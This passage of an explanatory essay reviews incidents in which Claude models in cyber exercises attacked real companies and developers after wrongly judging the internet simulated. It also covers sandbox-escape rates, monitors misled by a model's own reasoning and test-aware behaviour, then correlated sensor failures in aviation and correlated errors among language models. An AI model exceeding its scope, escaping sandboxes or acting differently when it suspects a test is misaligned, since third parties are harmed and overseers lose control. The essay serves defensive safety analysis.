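
This result may mean that Mythos 5 avoids harming real systems once the evidence leaves no doubt. It may also mean that the model gives more weight to plain statements than to technical evidence, which would help explain the influence of the false statement in the prompt. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the added line was both clearer than the other clues and written as a direct claim.

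Reminders worked too, but their effect faded quickly. The researchers inserted a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. When the message came immediately before Mythos 5 acted, the model stopped 90% of the time. This fell to 55% when the model took one more turn in between, and to 40% when it took three. Without a reminder it never stopped. An instruction given once at the start of a run with nearly 1,900 actions may therefore have little effect by the end, although the effect of a system prompt may not fade in the same way as that of a message in the middle of a run.

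All these percentages are based on grades assigned by language models, and people could not check every grade. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in single rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both conditions similarly. Most replays also started partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so they are better evidence of what changes a model's behavior than of how often a fresh run would go wrong the same way.

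### Giving the model a way to stop

The research model could not complete its exercise after its target shut down, and its instructions gave it no way to report this. The researchers changed the instructions so that it could end the task with a command if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. They also told it there would be no penalty for doing so.

When replayed from the point where it found the target missing, the model ended the task within four turns every time. When replayed from the later point where it had been debating whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns 40% of the time. The option to end the task was much more effective before the model had put effort into another route.

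In another test, the researchers replayed the debate and showed the research model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model read the evidence correctly and left the real systems alone, but it was still under pressure to finish an impossible task, and it always began searching for other targets that might be simulated.

In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to stop unprompted after it accidentally cut off its own target and recognised that the task was now impossible. The command for giving up was misconfigured, so the first attempt failed. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between attempts it entered another organisation's system.

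### Anthropic's change of view

In its July report, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. Anthropic argued that the models had done their assigned task under a false belief, which was arguably reasonable because the prompt had told them they were offline. It also noted that the research model, its newest, stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

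Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, blames operational security and two faults in the models, but adds that the set-up contributed to their behaviour. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models showed biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, meaning they pursued the task even when it could cause harm. It also said it should not have relied on what the models had written to make such strong claims in July about what they believed.

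The evidence that Mythos 5 was reckless is stronger than the evidence that it was biased. Showing that it read the evidence in a biased way requires deciding what a fair reading would have been, which is difficult when the simulation is convincing. Showing recklessness doesn't require that judgement. In the resampling test, when Mythos 5 saw clues that the target might be real, it usually wrote that this was possible, but it went ahead as often as before.

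The research model's decision to stop also turned out to be less reassuring than it first appeared. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further set of ten actions had the same independent chance, the probability of stopping within 100 actions would be

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%

and within 500 actions about 94%. But the chances may not be independent. A model that has explained away a warning once may do so again, and in that case it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

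The researchers also examined the models' internal activity. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, a tool that translates this activity into text produced a description of something real. This could mean the model had doubts it did not write down, but the tool can invent descriptions, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

### How much the false statement explains

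The false statement affected the research model's behavior. When the researchers added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that the internet was simulated, it never backed away from the real company, but it always did when the added sentence said that the situation was real. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

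Other models behaved differently after reading the same statement. The researchers gave several models Mythos 5's transcript up to the harmful decision and let each take one turn. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, its successor Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 every time. But the newer Opus 5 almost never held back on the research model's transcript, while Mythos 5.1 did so about 75% of the time. These figures are a rough guide to how the models would act in their own runs, because each was continuing another model's work for a single turn.

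In two of the four cases, the missing list of permitted targets was probably more important than the statement that the models had no internet access. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated, but treated the systems it found as part of the exercise.

Similar behaviour occurred in a separate test in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model wrote in its reasoning at one point that a public website was probably real. It still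 treated two unconnected software developers as part of the exercise.

The programmer Simon Willison found this "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had left the internet open and switched off the safeguards. Willison has a point about the set-up, but the set-up does not explain why the models behaved differently. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, although it was apparently used in only about a third of the runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the most serious attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

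AISI also found that explicitly telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person, unconnected with the test, did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*. This conflicts with Anthropic's finding that one explicit line ended the original route. However, the two tests used different transcripts, and Anthropic's line described a machine rather than a person. Together they suggest that an accurate statement can help, but that developers should not rely on it to stop a model. AISI also says it remains unclear when the models understood that they were acting in the real world, according to Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*.

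A better test of the false statement's effect would run the same exercise many times from the beginning with three different prompts: one saying that the model has no internet access, one not mentioning internet access, and one telling the model not to use the internet. Anthropic's published experiments changed later evidence and instructions but kept the original statement, so they cannot show how much of the behaviour it caused.

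#### What training may have contributed

The prompt also confirmed what the models may have learned to expect, that they were in a simulation. Many of their training tasks take place in simulations, so that conclusion has usually been right. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated.

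Training can also teach a model to accept that a task is impossible. Anthropic had early versions of tasks that rewarded a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle, but left them out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the final Mythos 5 had a median score of 4, compared with 2 for a version trained with more of these and similar tasks.

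### When a summary replaces the evidence

A long run eventually produces more text than a model can read at once. The harness then replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. The model can no longer see the original results, so it depends on the summary for what happened earlier.

Mythos 5's transcript contains two compactions. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm in roughly 5% to 25% of its answers before the first compaction and in almost none after it. After the second, the figure rose to about 40% and then settled near 30%. Anthropic notes these jumps but does not explain them. The first summary might have kept the conclusion that the internet was fake but left out the evidence against it. The second might have left out some of the reasoning the model had used to dismiss that evidence, which would have made it easier to reassess whether the internet was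 real.

In either case, the wording of the summary matters. "The simulated server returned a certificate" includes a conclusion in the observation, which the model or a person could more easily reconsider later if the summary read "The server returned a certificate that matches the public record." When the researchers asked the research model whether it had been biased, it offered in one reply to rewrite its notes to record only the verified facts. A developer's description of the environment could likewise state who checked the connection and when.

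### Newer models

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to test other models. In one, a model could find the flag only by going outside the permitted systems. A language model acting as an automated auditor adapted the scenario to draw out bad behaviour. Other tests used ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without getting past the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in.

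| Model | Severely harmful act in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they said that the environment was fake. They were right this time, which makes the results hard to interpret. The July incidents show that models can't always tell whether they are in a simulation, so a model that behaves badly only when it thinks it is in one could still do real harm.

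Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a later test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in the earlier test, so these rates depend heavily on the scenarios.

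The newest models are also more likely to suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that an internal sign of such suspicion was connected to a choice or action in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. If Mythos 5.2 stays in its sandbox partly because it suspects a test, the 3.1% may understate what it would do outside tests.

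METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, may provide independent evidence. Anthropic gave it access to transcripts and employees for an eight-week investigation, which the two can agree to extend, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of mid-November 2026. Its November report on Anthropic's use of AI in research is a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, is also separate and relied only on a report Anthropic wrote in August.

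### Checking what the prompt claims

In August, Anthropic asked outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated. A program can do this by trying to reach an outside address and refusing to start the exercise if it succeeds. The program must try this from every machine the model might enter, because the research model reached the internet through the practice machines it was supposed to attack, rather than through its own machine.

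Anthropic also recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". A configuration mistake can make the statement false, and the model may then infer that any website it reaches is fake. The instruction still applies after the same mistake, so a model that finds a working connection has a reason to stop.

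The prompt should also name the permitted targets, actions and networks. Anthropic thought in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have prevented the incidents. The Opus 4.7 replays support this, since a direct message forbidding access stopped every attempt. But the effect of reminders on Mythos 5 faded, so stating the scope once may not be enough.

Testers should confirm that each exercise can be solved, a check that AISI is also adding. This check would not have caught two of the four failures, because the research model's target shut down during the run and the early Opus 4.6 disabled its own target. Models therefore also need a working way to report that a task has become impossible, and testers should try the stop command before relying on it.

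None of these measures physically prevents a model from reaching the internet. Anthropic now asks for sandboxes whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and it has built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This kind of monitor needs independent evidence, such as network records, because a monitor that relies on the model's written reasoning can be misled by the same false account of where the model is running.

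## When several sources share one fault

A second or third source helps only if it is right when the first is wrong. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operating as XL Airways Germany flight 888T stalled and crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. It had three angle-of-attack sensors. Two had frozen at almost the same angle, so the flight control computers used the readings from those two and rejected the third, which was working.

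### How water got into the sensors

The official account is BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)* (2010), and Albright (2016) reproduces its main findings. XL Airways Germany was about to return the leased aircraft to Air New Zealand, so the flight was meant to check its systems after maintenance and repainting. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage with fresh water. They did not protect the angle-of-attack sensors, although the cleaning procedure required it, and water entered sensors 1 and 2.

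According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the procedure calls for adhesive tape over the gap between each sensor and the fuselage. In flight, electric heating keeps ice off the external vanes, but nothing heats the sensor bodies. Soon after the aircraft reached 32,000 feet, the water froze on the bearings inside and locked both vanes within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2° and 3.8°. Both are normal angles for cruising, and the crew received no warning that the sensors had stuck.

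The rinse was the common cause. Covers that protect the sensors can become another if nobody removes them. Airbus' *Aircraft protection during painting and washing* (2025) warns that covers left on the probes may cause incorrect indications on the next flight.

### Why the vote favoured the frozen pair

BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), by Germany's air accident investigators, describes the voting logic on an A321, a longer version of the A320:

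1. The computer receives an angle from each of the three sensors, through three separate air data units.
2. It calculates the mean of the three angles.
3. If one angle differs from the mean by more than a set threshold, the computer rejects the unit that supplied it.
4. As long as units 1 and 2 are both accepted, the computer uses only their angles in its later calculations.

Sensor 3 therefore serves as a check and a spare. It contributes to the mean in step 2, but not to the value that controls the aircraft.

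Suppose that two frozen sensors both read a and the working one reads x. The mean is (2a + x) / 3, so the distances from the mean are

working sensor: 2(x − a) / 3

each frozen sensor: (x − a) / 3

When two of three sensors freeze at similar readings, the working sensor is about twice as far from the mean as the frozen ones, so it always crosses the threshold first. With frozen readings of 4.2° and 3.8° and a true reading of 16°, the mean is 8°. The frozen sensors are about 4° from the mean, and the working one is 8° from it. The median would be 4.2°, which is also wrong.

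### What the frozen readings did

The A320's computers normally limit the angle of attack so that the aircraft does not stall, even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back. The crew planned to test this protection by slowing down until it took over. Airbus's manual specified 14,000 feet for the test, but the crew began it at about 4,000 feet.

The cockpit display marks the speeds at which the protection should act, and the computers calculate these from the angle of attack too. With the angle frozen, each displayed limit was a fixed fraction of the aircraft's current speed:

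displayed limit = k × current speed, with k below 1

As the aircraft slowed, the limit dropped too, so the aircraft could never reach it. The crew were still waiting for the protection to activate when the stall warning sounded at 99 knots. The warning came from sensor 3, whose reading could trigger the alarm but not the protection.

By then the automatic trim had moved the stabiliser to its full nose-up position. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the stick forward, but the thrust also raised the nose. The computers then switched to a simpler control mode without automatic trim. A message to trim by hand appeared, but nobody did so. The nose reached 57° above the horizon and the speed dropped below 40 knots. The recordings ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

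The BEA attributed the accident to the crew's loss of control during an improvised demonstration, when the blocked sensors prevented the protection from working. *Hands across the sea* (2011), a paper on the investigation, notes that the crew was "demonstrating - rather than checking" the protection. In a proper check, the pilots would have planned for the protection to fail. Airbus's manual told crews to do this and to decide beforehand how they would stop the test.

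### Evidence the frozen pair could not outvote

One of the aircraft's comparisons had detected the problem. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. The results differed, and the message CHECK GW (gross weight) appeared on a cockpit screen.

At a fixed angle of attack and flap setting, a wing's lift grows with the square of the airspeed, and in steady flight the lift equals the weight. If the angle reading stays frozen while the aircraft slows from 250 to 200 knots in level flight, the calculated weight falls to (200/250)², or 64%, of its earlier value, although the actual weight has barely changed. But the message about this discrepancy referred to weight, not to the sensors, and the crew did not notice it.

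The estimate used earlier for the 737 MAX, pitch minus climb angle, would also have exposed the fault. When the stall warning sounded, the nose was 18.6° above the horizon and the aircraft had been sinking slowly, which gives an angle of attack of about 20°. The two frozen sensors still showed angles typical of cruising.

### A second frozen pair

Six years later, two sensors on an A321 froze at the same time while it was climbing out of Bilbao, Spain, with 109 people on board. This time the protection acted when it was not needed. It acts at a lower angle as the aircraft flies faster relative to the speed of sound. BFU reports that the sensors had frozen at about 4.5° and the limit had fallen to 4.2°, so the computers treated an ordinary climb as an approaching stall. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at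 4,000 feet a minute.

The captain levelled off by pulling the stick fully back, but had to keep it more than halfway back to hold altitude. The computers rejected the working sensor about a minute after the autopilot was off, and a fault message named that sensor. Technicians on the ground first suggested switching off its air data unit if necessary. The crew tried this, but nothing changed. After looking at the readings, the technicians realised the other two sensors might be frozen. The crew then switched off air data unit 2, which disabled the protection and freed the stick almost an hour after the trouble began. They landed safely.

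A month later, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three air data units if this happened, and Europe's aviation regulator made the procedure mandatory the next day. One US Department of Transportation notice sets out a later rule requiring operators to replace certain sensors on the A320 family, and another requires new flight-computer software that better detects blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

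One way to detect a blocked vane is to look for a reading that stays constant while the aircraft's speed and pitch change. This tests each sensor by itself, so it can detect a frozen sensor even when a second one is also frozen. Several sources gave BFU analyses that searched airlines' flight data for such readings, using different methods.

### Air France 447

Sources with a common fault may also disagree, which makes the fault easier to detect. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the readings had become inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. A log of the aircraft's automatic messages, published by Mediapart (2016), includes a pitot probe fault and an alert that the air data units disagreed (NAV ADR DISAGREE).

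The pilots then had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, with unreliable speeds. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and hit the ocean about four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died. Holding normal cruise pitch and thrust would have kept the aircraft flying without any airspeed reading. The system had correctly stopped relying on its sensors, but handing control to the pilots only worked if they recognised what had failed and responded correctly.

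Australia's transport safety bureau, the ATSB, investigated an incident in which another crew faced a similar fault and landed safely. Blocked drain holes in the pitot probes caused errors in all three airspeed systems at various times during the take-off and climb. The pilots did not notice the wrong speeds, but the aircraft's computers detected them, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The alert telling the pilots to compare their three speeds did not appear at first because the screen did not have enough room for it.

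### Language models that share wrong answers

Developers sometimes have language models check one another, either by taking a vote among several models' answers to the same question or by having one model grade another's work. Both methods work best if the models make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Looking only at wrong answers matters because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right. The researchers used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the other by Stanford's Helm project.

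| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected by chance when both are wrong | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement found | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs of models above chance | 100% | 97.5% |

The chance figures assume that a model that gets a question wrong picks at random among the wrong options. Two models that are both wrong would then agree a third of the time on Helm's questions, which have three wrong options each, and a ninth of the time on most of the Hugging Face questions, which have nine.

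Some of the agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, models that have nothing in common will still tend to choose it. Suppose that models that get a question wrong choose the three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two independent models would then agree with probability

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54

which is already close to Helm's 60%. So the results do not show that most of the agreement comes from shared training or design. For a vote, though, the cause makes no difference, because a tempting wrong answer can win either way.

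#### What raises agreement

Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. Models of similar size also agreed more.

Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm. For two models from different companies, the researchers' formula predicts 52% agreement if both are one standard deviation less accurate than average, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. A developer who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get two that make very similar mistakes. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

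*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, the most common wrong answer would have drawn about 23% of them. On one question all 37 gave the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. Agreement this close can also be a sign that the answer key is wrong.

A more recent paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found a similar pattern in law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

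Weaker models in the group could also have lowered the vote's accuracy, but voting would have made up for much of this if the models had erred independently. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right about 95% of the time.

#### When one model grades another

A model that grades another model's answers will mark a wrong answer as right if the grader makes the same mistake. Suppose the grader gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and a weaker model gets the same 20 wrong plus 10 more. If the two give the same wrong answer on 12 of those 20, the grader accepts those 12 along with the 70 right answers, and the weaker model scores 82 instead of 70.

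A stronger model can get a score that is too low. If it gets only ten of those 20 wrong, its true score is 90. The grader rejects its right answers to the other ten and accepts six of its wrong ones, so the model scores 86. Kim and colleagues found both effects on the leaderboards, and the inflation was especially large when the grader came from the same company or model family as the model being graded. They recommend using questions with known answers to measure the error for each combination of grader and model.

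They also simulated hiring. Each firm ranked applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, roughly as many as if only five or six firms had ranked applicants at random. Not all of these rejections are mistakes, since sensible employers should agree about some unsuitable applicants. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is much less likely to get a different decision elsewhere than the number of firms suggests.

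### Pages copied from one origin

Copying is the extreme case of a common cause. Suppose each page about an event has a 10% chance of giving the wrong date. Five independent pages would all be wrong with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If four of them copied the first, all five would be wrong with probability 10%, because only one writer looked up the date. If they were wrong, those five pages would outvote four independent pages with the right date in a plain vote among retrieved passages.

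Shared mistakes are the best evidence of copying. Two pages that both give a correct date may each have looked it up, but two pages with the same unusual error probably did not make it separately. Suppose that an independent page is wrong about 5% of facts, and each fact has ten equally likely wrong values. The probabilities for one fact are:

| What the two pages show | If independent | If one copied the other | Ratio |
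|---|---|---|---|
| Same right value | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Same wrong value | 0.05 × 0.05 / 10 = 0.00025 | 0.05 | 200 |

Under these assumptions, one shared mistake is as strong a sign of copying as about 100 shared correct facts. Kim and colleagues compare models on their wrong answers for a similar reason.

The method needs some facts whose true values are already known, and these may not exist for an obscure subject. It can mistake a common misconception for copying, and it can miss a page that copied only the claim in question. Matching phrases, links and publication dates provide further clues, but a language model can rewrite a page so that no phrases match. Two reporters who interviewed the same press officer may share no text, yet their articles are still one source for what the officer told them.

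### Looking for independence

All three sensors on the Bilbao A321 had the same part number. Sensors from different makers would give some protection against a design or manufacturing flaw, but a jet of water could get into all of them. To guard against that, the aircraft needs a channel that works differently.

Airbus has developed one for airspeed. Its magazine Safety first (2025) describes a "Digital Back-Up Speed" based mainly on angle of attack, load factor (the g-force on the aircraft), weight and flap setting. The principle comes from the balance between lift and weight. If n is the load factor, W the weight, ρ the air density, S the wing area and C a lift coefficient that depends on the angle of attack and the flaps, then

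speed = √(2nW / (ρSC))

The formula does not use the pitot probes, so ice in all of them would not affect the estimate. Before this change, the autopilot needed at least two independent airspeed sources that agreed. The computers can now check the remaining measured speed against the estimate, which makes the autopilot more likely to stay available after a failure.

However, the estimate needs a correct angle of attack. Frozen vanes would make it wrong, and the weather that ices a pitot probe can also affect a vane. A fault elsewhere on the aircraft may disturb both. Several working probes may all give wrong readings if the air reaching them is disturbed. In May 2023 the radome, the cover over an airliner's nose, collapsed on an Air France A350. According to Aviation Week's *Bird Strike Damage Led To Air France A350 Airspeed Incident, BEA Says*, investigators think that poor maintenance after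 a bird strike probably caused the unreliable airspeeds that followed.

Using language models from different companies, the equivalent of using different makers, lowered agreement on Helm only slightly. Training on different data might help more, but general-purpose models probably learn from much of the same public text. A check that does not rely on a model's memory is a clearer change, such as a program that runs the code a model wrote, redoes its arithmetic or looks up a law in the official register. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly concludes that reliability has to come from better individual models or from grounding, which ties answers to outside evidence, rather than from consensus. For documents, the equivalent is to go back to the original record instead of finding another page that repeats it.

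A checker should also avoid reading the first system's account of events, because what a checker reads can matter more than which model it is. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Separate instances of Mythos 5, which did not see that reasoning, usually recognised that it was the real internet.

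Some checks also avoid the disputed question. A filter that blocks cyberattacks can work without determining whether the target is real. Anthropic studied three incidents in depth and found that the filter built for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all of them. However, such a filter also blocks legitimate security exercises.

### Measuring independence

The most direct measure compares how often two channels fail together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

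P(both wrong) / (P(A wrong) × P(B wrong))

A ratio of 1 means that the failures are independent, and a higher ratio means that they tend to coincide. For channels that give numbers, engineers can instead calculate the correlation between their errors, written r here. If n channels are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, their average is as good as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

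independent channels.

The study by Castle and colleagues, in which volunteers wore four glucose sensors at once, gives a rough example. Averaging the four lowered the error from 14.8% to 11.6%. The error of an average falls with the square root of the number of independent sensors, so the four were worth about (14.8 / 11.6)², or 1.6 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49 between the sensors' errors. At that correlation, the formula gives at most 1 / 0.49, so even a hundred such sensors would be worth only about two independent ones.

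For models that choose among fixed answers, Kim and colleagues' agreement rate serves the same purpose. They also describe a measure by Goel and colleagues that adjusts for each model's accuracy and uses the probabilities a model gives to all the options, not only its final choice. This measure can detect when two models nearly made the same mistake.

Every such measurement depends on the conditions in which someone made it. Suppose that two speed probes each fail on 0.1% of flights in ordinary weather and on 50% of flights in severe icing, which occurs on one flight in 100. Within each kind of weather, they fail independently. In ordinary weather both fail on one flight in a million. Over all flights, the probability is

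0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025

or one flight in 400. Each probe fails on about 0.6% of all flights, so independence would predict one double failure in roughly 28,000. Engineers who tested the probes only in ordinary weather would find them perfectly independent and underestimate the risk of a double failure by a factor of 2,500.

Engineers can test for the shared causes of failure they think of, such as ice, fog or a false document copied to several websites. They can also deliberately corrupt one origin and see which channels change. But tests cannot include causes that nobody has considered, and records of double failures accumulate slowly because such failures are rare.
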